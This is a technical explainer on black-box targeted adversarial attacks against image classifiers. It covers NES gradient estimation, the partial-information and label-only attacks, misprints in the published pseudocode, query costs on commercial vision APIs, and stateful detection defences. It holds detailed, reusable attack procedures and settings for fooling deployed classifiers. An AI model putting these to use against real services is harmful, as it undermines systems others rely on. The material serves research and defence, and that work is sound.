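# Starting Points for Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers

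## Why a targeted attack needs a starting image

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. In image classification, where a model assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. For example, a classifier may output "lion" for a photograph that still looks like a water bottle. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the target class t, which the attacker chose beforehand.

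Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed just by changing the predicted label from one breed to another. *Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) leaves untargeted attacks out of its experiments for this reason.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internal parameters and can therefore compute the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes raise the score of t fastest, and change the image in that direction. A black-box attacker can only send images to the classifier and read its answers. Each image sent, together with the answer returned, is a query, and the maximum number of queries an attack may use is its query budget.

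### How small a change has to be

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines the attacker's task as finding an image x′ that the classifier assigns to a target class t and whose distance from the original image x is below a limit ε. The pixel-by-pixel difference x′ − x is the perturbation. Researchers usually measure its size by the l-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the l2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

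Suppose an image has only four pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The original is (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) and the altered image is (0.25, 0.45, 0.70, 0.92), so the changes are 0.05, −0.05, 0 and 0.02. The l-infinity distance is 0.05. The l2 distance is √(0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0 + 0.0004), or about 0.073.

A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 such values, because each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. If every value changes by 0.05, the l-infinity distance is 0.05, but the l2 distance is 0.05 × √268,203, or about 25.89. Diehl and colleagues used 25.89 as their l2 limit to keep it roughly in line with attacks that allow an l-infinity distance of 0.05. The two limits still allow different changes. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by both measures, which is well within the l2 limit but twenty times the l-infinity limit.

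### What an attacker learns from one query

Under full-score feedback, the classifier returns a score for every class. A single query then tells the attacker how strongly the classifier favours t, even if t ranks 700th, and two queries on slightly different images show whether a change helped. Ilyas and colleagues estimate the gradient from such pairs. They draw a random noise pattern u, pick a small step σ, query both x + σu and x − σu, and take the difference

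P(t | x + σu) − P(t | x − σu),

where P(t | x) is the score of t for image x. A positive difference means that moving along u raises the target's score. They weight each noise pattern by its difference and average over 50 samples, which gives a usable direction for one step.

With top-k feedback, the classifier returns scores for only its k highest-ranked classes. If t is on the list, the attacker reads its score as before. Otherwise, the attacker learns only that t scores no higher than the last class listed. Many commercial services work roughly like this. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, it returned up to ten labels, varying in number by image, with confidence scores that did not add up to one. Amazon's image labelling service by default leaves out labels below 55% confidence and returns at most 1,000, according to AWS's *DetectLabels* documentation. The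 caller can change the confidence threshold, so an attacker partly controls the length of the list.

With label-only feedback, the classifier returns one label or a ranked list of labels, without scores, as a photo-tagging app might. From a single label, the attacker learns only whether the target class t is the top class, and nothing else about t. A ranked list also gives the position of t if t is on it. Papers often call the single-label case "hard-label" or "decision-based".

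### No signal at the original image

Under full-score feedback, an attack can start from the original image. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, describes this as the usual practice in that setting, with the attack gradually searching for better perturbations. This works because the score of the target class t changes as the pixels change, even though it may be tiny at first.

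Suppose the classifier has 1,000 classes and returns the top five. If it classifies the original image correctly, that image's class takes one place, which leaves four for the 999 possible targets. A target picked at random is therefore missing from the list in 995 cases out of 999. If the classifier returns only its top class, the target is always missing.

When t is not on the list, the gradient estimate fails. Neither x + σu nor x − σu returns a score for t, and if the attacker counts a missing score as zero, the difference is zero for every noise pattern. Under label-only feedback, both queries typically return the original's class. The attacker can try thousands of small changes and get the same answer each time, without learning which ones moved the image closer to t. Ilyas and colleagues had this problem when they tried to make Google's service label a photograph of skiers as "dog".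 The labels for the unaltered photograph included "skiing" and "ski" but not "dog".

In *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) start their untargeted attack by adding random noise to the image until its label changes. They call the same approach "almost impossible" when the attacker needs a chosen class t.

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured something closely related: how often changing an image along a fixed pattern reaches the target class. They took 5,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets and moved every pixel value of each image up or down by the same amount, trying 200 amounts across the whole range from 0 to 1. When they copied the pattern of ups and downs from a random image outside the target class (up where that image is brighter than the original, down where it is darker), they reached the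 target class at some point in 0.5% of cases on ImageNet. When they copied it from a target-class image, an ordinary picture that the classifier already assigns to t, the figure was 10.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the two figures were 21.5% and 38.7%. The amounts went far beyond any permissible perturbation, so even the hits were only starting points. The pattern keeps only the sign of each change and not its size, so following it usually does not lead to the picture it came from, and the 10.1% therefore does not show that target-class images are poor starting images.

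Yuan and colleagues also compared complete attacks under label-only feedback, with 1,000 trials per dataset. RayS starts from the original image and uses no target-class image, while HSJA starts from a target-class image. The table shows the share of trials in which each attack succeeded within 5,000 queries.

| Dataset | Classes | l-infinity limit | RayS, from the original | HSJA, from a target-class image |
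|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.03 | 38.9% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.03 | 3.0% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0% | 35.5% |

With ten classes, the original image is a workable starting point, and at 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, RayS was ahead by 14.1% to 8.7%. With 1,000 classes, RayS never succeeded, despite a much looser limit. RayS was originally an untargeted method, so some of the gap probably comes from how it searches rather than where it starts. Still, the drop from 38.9% to zero is roughly what one would expect from the missing signal.

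### The original or a target-class image

A targeted adversarial image must be classified as t and lie close to the original. Diehl and colleagues (2019) found that existing attacks started either from the original, which is not classified as t, or from an image of the target class, which is far from the original.

A search that starts from the original image has to find the target class in a space of 268,203 dimensions, and when feedback is limited, the attacker gets no information about where that class is until the search reaches it. Diehl and colleagues describe this approach as unreliable and requiring many queries, even with estimated gradients or help from another model.

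A search that starts from an image of the target class t has to move toward the original image without leaving that class. This suits limited feedback because the attacker has both images and can compute the distance between them without a query. The attacker needs queries only to check whether the image is still in class t after a move. Some moves keep it there and others don't, so even a single returned label is informative. The attacker also has an image of class t at every stage. If the query budget runs out early, the result is an image with too large a perturbation, whereas a failed search from the original may produce no image of class t at all.

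The distance between the original and the starting image can be large. If two unrelated photographs differed by 0.3 at every pixel value, their l2 distance would be about 155, six times the limit that Diehl and colleagues set. Liu and colleagues had to redesign their attack because of this distance. Their untargeted version assumes that the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another, is nearly flat around the image. They could not assume this across the gap between an original and a target-class image, so their targeted version first moves along the straight line between the two to a point where the class is about to change, then moves along the boundary from there. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) treats the long first stretch as a separate problem, on the grounds that estimating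 the boundary's local shape typically helps only once the image is close to it.

Attackers can cover the distance or reduce it in several ways. Ilyas and colleagues alternate between raising the score of t and shrinking the permitted distance. Diehl and colleagues build a composite by pasting small parts of target-class images into the original, so that less of the picture must change. Other attackers start from a surrogate model, a classifier they hold locally and use as a stand-in for the one under attack.

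All of this assumes that the attacker has an image of the target class. Yuan and colleagues state in their threat model that the attacker has at least one picture that the classifier already assigns to t, though not necessarily one from its training data. Suya and colleagues put most label-only attacks under "no auxiliary data", even though they note that such attacks usually require a reference image. Such an image is easy to find for "dog", but harder if the target is a particular person's face or if the provider publishes no list of its classes, as was the case with Google's service in 2018. The classifier must also assign the picture to t, which a human label does not guarantee. The ImageNet model in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues has an accuracy of 74.4%, so about one picture in four would fail. The attacker can check a picture with one query.

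### Why queries are scarce

Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier under all three kinds of feedback, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05. The last two columns below show the cost and time for their median query counts. The cost is based on the label-detection rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*. The first 1,000 images a month are free, and the next several million cost $1.50 per 1,000. The time is based on Google Cloud's default limit of 1,800 label-detection requests a minute.

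| Feedback | Starting image | Success rate | Median queries | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-score | Original | 99.2% | 11,550 | $16 | 6 minutes |
| Top class with its score | Target-class image | 93.6% | 49,624 | $73 | 28 minutes |
| Top label only | Target-class image | 90% | 2.7 million | $4,050 | 25 hours |

The conversion is only a rough guide, since a commercial service with thousands of labels may well need more queries than a laboratory classifier. Still, it suggests that price and rate limits hardly protect a single image when the classifier returns scores. They matter when an attacker wants thousands of adversarial images or receives only labels. Label-only attacks now need far fewer queries than they did in 2018. Yuan and colleagues succeed on 40.2% of ImageNet images within 5,000 queries, although their limit of 0.2 is four times looser.

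Detection may be the more serious constraint. An attack sends long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers seldom do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that a service store each user's recent queries, measure the distance from each new image to its nearest neighbours among them, and cancel the account when the average distance falls too low. They measure the difficulty of an attack by the number of accounts it needs, because after each cancellation the attacker must open another, perhaps with a new phone number or credit card. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a check on how the returned scores change over time. They report true positive rates of up to 100% against four well-known attacks, including HSJA, with false positive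 rates of at most 6%, which could still mean many false alarms on a busy service.

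## Alternating between target score and perturbation size

Under top-k feedback, an attacker who starts from a target-class image can read the score of t from the first query, but must keep t among the top k classes to go on reading it as the image moves closer to the original. Ilyas and colleagues introduced the partial-information attack, to their knowledge the first designed for this kind of feedback. It alternates between changing the image to raise the score of t and tightening the limit on how far any pixel value may differ from the original. Tightening brings the image closer but usually lowers the score again.

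### Estimating the gradient from pairs of noisy images

Ilyas and colleagues estimate the gradient with paired noisy queries, a technique from natural evolution strategies (NES), which optimise a function without computing its derivatives.

Let F(x) be the score of t for image x. NES replaces F with its average over random noise around x:

J(x) = E[F(x + σu)].

Here the noise pattern u has one independent draw from the standard normal distribution for each pixel value, σ scales the noise, and E stands for the average over all possible patterns. Write θ = x + σu for the noisy image and π(θ | x) for its probability density, a bell curve centred on x. Then

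J(x) = ∫ F(θ) π(θ | x) dθ.

A change in x shifts the bell curve but does not alter the score F(θ) of any particular image θ. The derivative with respect to x therefore acts only on π, and because ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇J(x) = ∫ F(θ) π(θ | x) ∇log π(θ | x) dθ = E[F(θ) ∇log π(θ | x)].

For this bell curve, log π is −‖θ − x‖² / 2σ² plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is (θ − x)/σ², which equals u/σ. So

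∇J(x) = (1/σ) E[F(x + σu) u].

The right-hand side contains no derivative of F, so the attacker can approximate it by drawing noise patterns, querying the classifier with the noisy images, multiplying each pattern by the resulting score and averaging the products.

A small sample of single noisy images would give a very poor estimate. For small σ, F(x + σu) is roughly F(x) + σ(∇F · u), so one noisy image contributes

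F(x)u/σ + (∇F · u)u.

The first term carries no information about the gradient. It averages out over very many patterns, but if the score is 0.9 and σ is 0.001, it equals 900u and swamps everything else in a sample of 50. Ilyas and colleagues avoid this by querying in pairs, a technique called antithetic sampling. F(x) cancels in the difference, and the estimate from m pairs is

g = (1/2σm) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

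Suppose the score is 0.9003 at x + σu and 0.8999 at x − σu, with σ = 0.001. The slope along u is 0.0004/0.002 = 0.2, so the pair contributes 0.2u to the sum before averaging. If the two scores were swapped, the pair would contribute −0.2u, which also points toward a higher score.

*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the same method, explains the estimate as a set of slopes measured along random directions. Random directions are nearly perpendicular to one another in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixel values, so each pair of queries supplies almost entirely new information. NES estimates a gradient with 50 queries, whereas measuring the slope for every pixel value separately would take 536,406, two for each of the 268,203 values in a 299 by 299 photograph.

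The gradient estimate is crude. With 50 queries the attacker measures 25 slopes in a space of 268,203 dimensions, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, which means they are almost at right angles. That is still about five times the alignment of a typical random direction, and for small σ the estimate never points in a direction that lowers the score, because each pair of queries contributes its pattern with the sign that raises it. The attack makes progress by taking hundreds of such steps. Ilyas and colleagues also cite a theorem that bounds the length of the estimated gradient in terms of the true one, but this does not guarantee a good direction.

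Under full-score feedback, the attacker starts from the original image, moves every pixel value by a fixed step η in the direction given by the sign of g, and clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. Top-k feedback requires a different starting point and a limit that changes during the attack.

### The loop

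A box of size ε is the set of images in which every pixel value is within ε of its value in the original image. The attacker clips an image into the box by replacing each value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. The table shows clipping for an image with four pixel values.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
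| Target-class image | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Clipped, ε = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Clipped, ε = 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Clipped, ε = 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Clipping the target-class image to a box of size 0.5 around the original changes only the values that differ most from the original, so much of the target-class image remains. At 0.05, clipping alone leaves the original with a faint trace of the target-class image, and a classifier would probably return the original's class. The attack therefore adjusts the image between reductions in box size so that t stays among the classifier's top predictions.

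With a few misprints corrected, the algorithm of Ilyas and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Clip the target-class image into a box of size ε = 0.5 around the original.
2. Estimate the gradient of the score of t at the current image.
3. Take a step of size η in the direction that raises the score, clip the result into the box, and query it.
4. If t is among the top k classes, accept the new image, shrink the box by δ = 0.001 and return to step 2.
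5. If t is missing, halve η and try again from the same image with the same gradient.
6. If η falls below a set minimum, keep the old image, widen the box by δ, halve δ, shrink the box by the new δ and return to step 2.

The loop ends when ε has reached its limit of 0.05 and t is the top class. η resets to its largest value for each new gradient.

Steps 5 and 6 deal with different causes of failure. The gradient is a local estimate, so a long step may overshoot into a region where the score of t is lower, and a shorter step can fix that. As η approaches zero, the candidate approaches the current image clipped to the reduced box. If t is still missing from the list at that point, the reduction removed it, and no step size along that gradient is likely to help.

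Suppose the attack has accepted an image at ε = 0.300 and then fails at 0.299 with every step size. It widens the box to 0.300, halves δ to 0.0005 and tries 0.2995, halfway between the two. It also draws new noise patterns to estimate the next gradient, so that gradient may point in a more useful direction. Testing each candidate takes only one query, while estimating a new gradient takes 50.

### What the top-k condition protects

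The condition in step 4 ensures that the attacker can still see the score of t. As long as t is on the list for the current image, the next round of queries can show which changes raise its score. If the attacker shrank the box straight to 0.05, t would probably drop off the list, and the attacker would have no signal to follow, as was the case with the original image.

Requiring t to stay in the top k is weaker than requiring the image to stay in the target class, unless k = 1, when the two are the same. With k = 10, t may fall to tenth place while the box shrinks, as long as it is first at the end. The Boundary Attack, which other researchers developed around the same time, also moves from a target-class image towards the original, but it keeps the image in the target class throughout and uses only labels. When a classifier returns no scores, Ilyas and colleagues keep the loop and replace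 the score with a substitute based on the rank of t.

Their paper also gives a formula for the shrinking step, which selects the smallest box in which t is still on the list. An attacker who followed it exactly would push t to the edge of the list in every round. The fixed reduction of 0.001 is more cautious and will usually keep t further from the edge.

That room matters because the check covers only the accepted image, while the next gradient comes from 50 noisy neighbours. With σ = 0.001, each neighbour lies at an l2 distance of about 0.52 from the image. If t is barely on the list for the image, it may be missing for some neighbours, which leaves their scores unknown. The printed algorithm does not cover this case. An implementer might count the missing scores as zero, which still marks those directions as bad but exaggerates the slope.

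### Misprints and a second implementation

The formula for the shrinking step does not work as printed. It requires the rank of t to be less than k, but Ilyas and colleagues give the top class rank 1, so no class can satisfy the condition when k = 1, the case they tested in 2018. The condition must be "at most k". The pseudocode in the same paper is correct, since it checks only whether t is among the top k. The formula had already appeared in the 2017 paper, where the tests used k = 10 and the error would only have required t to be in the top 9 instead of the top 10.

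The sign of the update is also wrong as printed. The pseudocode estimates the gradient of the target's probability and then subtracts it from the image, which would lower that probability. Subtraction is correct if g is the gradient of a loss that falls as the probability rises, such as its negative logarithm. The pseudocode was probably meant to use such a loss instead of the probability.

A third problem is that the pseudocode clips the candidates that follow a failed check, but not the first candidate after each new gradient, which must also be clipped. If every first candidate passed, the attack would reduce ε without bringing the image within the new limit, and could end with an image far outside it. The stopping rule also has a smaller error. It compares the target class with the highest probability, when it should compare it with the class that has the highest probability.

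MindArmour, the security library for Huawei's machine-learning framework MindSpore (2019), includes an independent implementation of the attack. Its code handles the three larger points the same way: it checks whether t is in the top k, subtracts the gradient of a loss, and clips every candidate before querying it. This is evidence of how other engineers understood the attack, but not of what Ilyas and colleagues ran. The printed algorithm is also an incomplete record of their experiments, because they mention further optimisations, such as step-size adjustments, that appear only in their source code.

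MindSpore also departs from the printed algorithm in ways that affect the cost. The table uses the default settings in its code.

| | Printed algorithm | MindSpore |
|---|---|---|
| First box | 0.5 | 1.0, which leaves the target-class image intact |
| Step | Along the gradient | Along the sign of the gradient, averaged with earlier ones |
| When the box shrinks | After every accepted step | Only if the score of t around the current image averages about 78% or more |
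| Size of a reduction | 0.001, halved after each failure | First proposal 0.5; at least 0.1 again after each success |
| If every step size fails | Widens the box | Halves the proposed reduction |
| When it gives up | At the query limit | At the query limit, or when the proposed reduction falls below 0.002 |

The size of the first box matters because the printed algorithm clips the target-class image to within 0.5 of the original image without checking that t is still on the list. If t is gone, the attack has no signal, and widening the box does not restore the lost pixel values. A first box of 1.0 prevents this because pixel values can differ by at most 1, so nothing is clipped. In their code repository, *limited blackbox attacks*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) have users compute the starting images with a separate script before the attack.

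MindSpore's 78% threshold gives the attack a margin by requiring a high target score before it shrinks the box, which lowers the score. The code implements this threshold by requiring an average loss below 0.25, approximately the negative logarithm of 0.78. After a successful check, the code applies only half of the proposed reduction. For example, if the current box size is 1.0 and an image passes the check in a box of 0.5, the new size is 0.75, which leaves room for the next step.

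However, MindSpore's treatment of missing scores looks fragile. It sets the score to zero and takes the negative logarithm, which is infinite. A single neighbour with a missing score therefore makes the gradient estimate infinite, and averaging with earlier gradients carries the infinity into later rounds. The threshold makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

### What the shrinking costs

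With the published settings, shrinking the box from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 reductions. If each follows one gradient estimate of 50 queries, the estimates take 22,500 queries and the checks another 450, for a total of roughly 22,950. Ilyas and colleagues report a median of 49,624 queries for k = 1, a little over twice as many.

Failures could easily account for the difference, because the printed algorithm halves δ after each one and never raises it again. If an attack fails once at ε = 0.3 and once at 0.2, it needs 200 reductions to get from 0.5 to 0.3, another 200 at half the size to reach 0.2, and 600 at a quarter of the size to reach 0.05. Two failures in the whole run would thus lead to 1,000 reductions and about 50,000 queries, which is enough to reach the reported median.

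This calculation is only illustrative, because it assumes that the experiments followed the printed algorithm and because the number of queries per gradient is uncertain. The paper gives a population size of 50, which according to the text includes both members of each pair, so a gradient takes 50 queries. The pseudocode instead draws 50 patterns and queries each one twice, so a gradient takes 100 queries and the 450 reductions take 45,000, which is close to the reported median even with no failures. The median for the full-score attack, 11,550, is a multiple of 50 but not of 100, which slightly favours 50 queries per gradient.

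The number of reductions depends heavily on the reduction schedule. The 450 reductions come from one choice of δ, and the attack does not inherently need that many. Under MindSpore's rules, an attack that never failed a check could go from 1.0 to 0.05 in four reductions (to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05). Real runs will need more, since large reductions often fail and each one has to wait until the score is high enough.

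### Results on ImageNet

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 78% accuracy. They drew 1,000 test images at random, gave each a random target class, and limited the attack to an l-infinity distance of 0.05 and one million queries. They used the same settings for all images rather than tuning them for individual images. In the 2017 tests, the attack started from a picture of the target class from the same test set.

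| Paper | Scores returned | Starting image | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | All 1,000 | Original | 99.2% | 24,780 (mean) |
| 2017 | Top 10 | Target-class image | 95.5% | 104,342 (mean) |
| 2018 | All 1,000 | Original | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| 2018 | Top 1 | Target-class image | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |

Another version of the 2018 paper gives 11,650 queries and a success rate of 93.7%, a negligible difference.

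The table's 2017 figures are means and its 2018 figures are medians, so they aren't directly comparable. A few very long runs pull a mean upward, and for the full-score attack the mean is more than twice the median. The table therefore doesn't show that an attacker needs twice as many queries with ten scores as with one. A fairer comparison is between each top-k attack and the full-score attack in the same paper. The top-10 attack needed 4.2 times as many queries as the full-score attack, and the top-1 attack needed 4.3 times as many.

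The success rate was only 1.9 percentage points higher with ten scores than with one, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 images per test. The extra scores may have helped so little because the attack starts with t in first place and shrinks the box in very small steps, so t seldom falls far enough for the lower places to matter. Other settings may also have changed between the two papers. A test with several values of k and everything else fixed would show whether the extra scores help, but neither paper reports one.

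The results also do not isolate the effect of the starting image. The full-score attack starts from the original image and stays inside a fixed box of 0.05, while the top-k attack starts from another photograph and has to shrink the box as it proceeds. The fourfold increase in queries therefore reflects both the loss of information and the greater distance the attack has to cover. At 50 queries per gradient, the median full-score attack took 231 gradient steps and the median top-1 attack took about 970. The scheduled reductions in box size alone would account for 450 of those 970 steps.

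The tests do establish that a single score is enough for a targeted attack. An attacker who had one picture of the target class and saw only the top class and its score succeeded more than 90% of the time against a classifier with 1,000 classes. Withholding the other 999 scores slowed the attack but prevented few successes.

### The Google Cloud Vision demonstration

In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues also ran the attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, which they describe as the first targeted attack on a commercial system that returns only part of its output. They started from a photograph of a dog that the service labelled "dog" and moved it towards a photograph of skiers, with an l-infinity limit of 0.1, twice the limit in the ImageNet tests. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service still labelled it "dog".

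The attack could work despite several differences between the service and a laboratory classifier. It needs no list of classes, because the attacker only has to know one label that the service returns for the starting image. It does not need true probabilities, because NES uses differences between scores of the same label, so any score that rises with the classifier's confidence will do. The varying length of the returned list was harder to handle, because k then changes from image to image. A workable rule is to check whether "dog" is anywhere on the list.

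Ilyas and colleagues report that the service labelled the final image "dog" at 91%, "dog like mammal" at 87%, "snow" at 84%, and "arctic", "winter" and "ice" at between 65% and 70%. It no longer returned "skiing" and "ski", which it had given for the unaltered photograph. The attack had raised only the score of "dog", and the service still recognised much of the scene.

The researchers also ran an untargeted attack on the service, which needed no second photograph. Starting from a picture of a rifle, they lowered the highest score among labels related to guns, again with a limit of 0.1. The service returned labels such as "weapon" and "firearm" for the unaltered picture, so the attack had scores to lower from the first query.

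*Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI*, a post by the researchers' own group, LabSix, offered the original and altered images for download so that readers could try them on Google's public demo. The demonstration showed that the method could work outside the laboratory, but it covers only one targeted example on the service as it was in 2017. It doesn't provide a success rate for commercial systems or show how the same attack would perform against Google's current models.

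## Replacing scores with ranks or labels

The alternating attack needs a number that rises as the image moves further into the target class t. When a classifier returns labels without scores, the attacker can see at most t's position in a ranked list of k labels. Ilyas and colleagues turn that position into a substitute score and leave the rest of the loop unchanged.

### The discretised score and its average

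The substitute starts from what Ilyas and colleagues call the discretised score,

R(x) = k − rank(t | x),

where the top class has rank 1. With k = 5, first place gives R = 4 and fifth place gives R = 0.

R is a poor replacement for the score because it moves in whole steps. If t is third for both x + σu and x − σu, the difference between the two is zero, even if one of the images has a clearly higher score for t. The attack therefore averages R over many slightly altered copies of the image:

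S(x) = E[R(x + δ)].

Here δ adds an independent random amount between −μ and μ to every pixel value. In practice the attacker queries the classifier on n noisy copies of the image and averages the results.

Suppose k = 5 and the attacker queries five copies, in which t ranks 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2. The values of R are 2, 3, 2, 1 and 3, so the estimate of S is 11/5 = 2.2. If the same procedure gives 2.2 around x + σu and 1.8 around x − σu, the attacker concludes that moving along u helps t, as it would from a higher score.

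S changes gradually because it depends on how much of the neighbourhood lies on each side of a step. If t is third in 80% of the neighbourhood and second in the other 20%, then S = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. A small move that raises the 20% to 30% raises S to 2.3, while R at the image itself stays at 2 until the image crosses into the region where t is second. However, S has to be estimated, and with 50 copies at each point, chance would put the estimates of 2.2 and 2.3 in the wrong order about one time in eight.

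If t has the same rank in every copy, S equals R and averaging adds no information. When this happens around all the noisy images in a round, the differences are all zero and so is the gradient estimate. The score of t may still be rising, say from 0.11 to 0.14, without the attacker knowing. A longer list makes a zero estimate less likely because S then varies wherever t moves up or down a place, whereas with a single label it varies only near the decision boundary.

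### Missing labels and the single-label case

The formula for R gives no value for an image whose list does not include t. The choice of that value matters most when k = 1, because R is then 1 − 1 = 0 even if t is the top class. If an implementer also assigns zero when t is missing, S is 0 everywhere and the attack has no signal.

MindArmour's version of the attack, in Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.natural_evolutionary_strategy* (2019), avoids this by scoring a label k if it is first on the list, 1 if it is last, and 0 if it is missing. These scores equal the printed formula plus one, with a missing label treated as rank k + 1. The added constant cancels when the attacker subtracts one S from another. For k = 1, S is the share of noisy copies that the classifier labels t. In a blog post, Ilyas and colleagues also describe their score as the percentage of similar images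 that the classifier assigns to the target class, so their experiments probably used an equivalent rule.

For longer lists, the rule loses some information, because when k = 5, t gets the same value in 6th place as in 600th. This does little harm as long as the attack keeps t on the list for most copies.

Huawei's code is reliable for the scoring but not for the gradient estimate. It averages S over all the noisy images into one number before multiplying by the noise patterns. Since the patterns come in opposite pairs, they cancel, and the estimated gradient is only rounding error. A working version has to keep a separate S for each noisy image.

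### How far to sample

Ilyas and colleagues set μ to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file with 256 levels per colour. If μ is too small, nearly all the copies have the same rank and S jumps as R does. If μ is too large, S averages over a wide region where the boundary may bend, so the direction that raises S may not be the best direction at the image itself.

The useful region is very thin because images have so many dimensions. In a 299 by 299 photograph, the NES noise and the sampling noise together move the image by an l2 distance of about 0.6, but almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. The perpendicular part, which determines whether the label changes, has a standard deviation of only √(0.001² + 0.001²/3), or about 0.00115. The table applies this to one gradient estimate of 2,500 queries, assuming that k = 1 and that the boundary is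 flat at this scale.

| l2 distance from the image to the boundary | Queries expected to return a label from the other side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 |
| 0.001 | 483 |
| 0.002 | 104 |
| 0.003 | 12 |
| 0.004 | Fewer than 1 |

When the image is on the boundary, the labels split evenly, and each one helps show which directions lead into the target class. At a distance of 0.004 from the boundary, a typical round of 2,500 queries returns the same label every time. Real boundaries curve, so the exact distances will differ, but the labels should still quickly become less informative as the image moves away.

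This changes the role of the shrinking box. When the classifier returns scores, the attacker benefits from keeping the image some distance from the point where t drops off the list, but with labels alone, too much distance leaves no signal for estimating a gradient. While the image is deep inside the target class, the attack can shrink the box without a gradient because t stays on top. It needs a direction once a reduction fails, and by then the image is usually closer to the boundary.

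Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, analyse the same trade-off for HSJA, which searches for the boundary again before every gradient estimate. Let M be the score of t minus the highest score of any other class, so that M = 0 on the boundary. HSJA samples points at an l2 distance r from a boundary point and reads one label for each. The cosine of the angle between its average estimate and the true gradient of M is at least

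1 − 9L²r²d² / (8‖∇M‖²),

where d is the number of pixel values and L limits how quickly the gradient of M can change. The possible error grows with the square of the radius, which favours a small r. But a binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, and if r is too small compared with the remaining gap, nearly all the samples fall on one side. HSJA therefore ties its radius to the current distance from the original image, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use the same μ throughout.

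Chen and colleagues also point out that existing label-only attacks all depend on queries near the boundary. They suggest that a service might hamper them by returning "unknown" for images it classifies with low confidence.

Image formats impose a further lower limit on μ. Neighbouring brightness levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart, so a value must change by almost 0.002 to round to the next level. If an attacker added noise of up to 0.001 to a picture already stored in this format and saved the copies as ordinary files, they would all be identical to the original. NES noise with σ = 0.001 would change only about one value in twenty after rounding. The published settings suit a laboratory classifier that accepts unrounded numbers, and an attacker who uploads files would probably need larger ones.

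### What a gradient costs without scores

Ilyas and colleagues tested the label-only attack on only 100 images. It succeeded on 90% of them, with a median of 2.7 million queries. The margin of error on the 90% is about six percentage points, so the attack may be as reliable as the top-1 attack, which succeeded on 93.6%. The label-only attack can also use a ranked list of several labels, but the test used k = 1, where R reduces to a yes or no, so the results don't show how much a longer list would help.

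The paper does not break down the 2.7 million queries, but its settings suggest where they went. Each gradient estimate uses 50 NES points, and each point needs 50 noisy copies to estimate S:

50 × 50 = 2,500 queries per gradient.

The top-1 attack needs 50 queries for each gradient estimate, and the label-only attack needs 2,500. Both also spend at least one query checking each step. The top-1 median therefore corresponds to about 970 steps (49,624 / 51), and the label-only median to about 1,080 (2.7 million / 2,501). By this calculation, the attacks take a similar number of steps, but the label-only attack uses about 50 times as many queries per step, which accounts for nearly all of the roughly 54-fold difference between the medians. If each gradient estimate used 100 NES points, as the pseudocode implies, both step counts would be about half as large and would still be similar.

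Many of these queries look avoidable. NES already averages over random noise, so an attacker could use it on single labels without computing S first, and would gain more from measuring many directions roughly than a few precisely. For an image exactly on a flat boundary, 50 NES points with 50 copies each test only 25 directions, since the points come in opposite pairs, and the resulting estimate has a cosine of about 0.009 with the true gradient. Using the same 2,500 queries to get one label for each of 2,500 different directions would give a cosine of about 0.08.

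HSJA takes the second approach. Chen and colleagues compared it with other attacks, including the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, and found HSJA more efficient. They allowed at most 25,000 queries per image, enough for only ten steps of the older attack at 2,500 queries per gradient. The comparison fairly tests what an attacker can do with few queries, but it gives little evidence of how close the older attack would get to the original image with more.

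### Optimising from rankings alone

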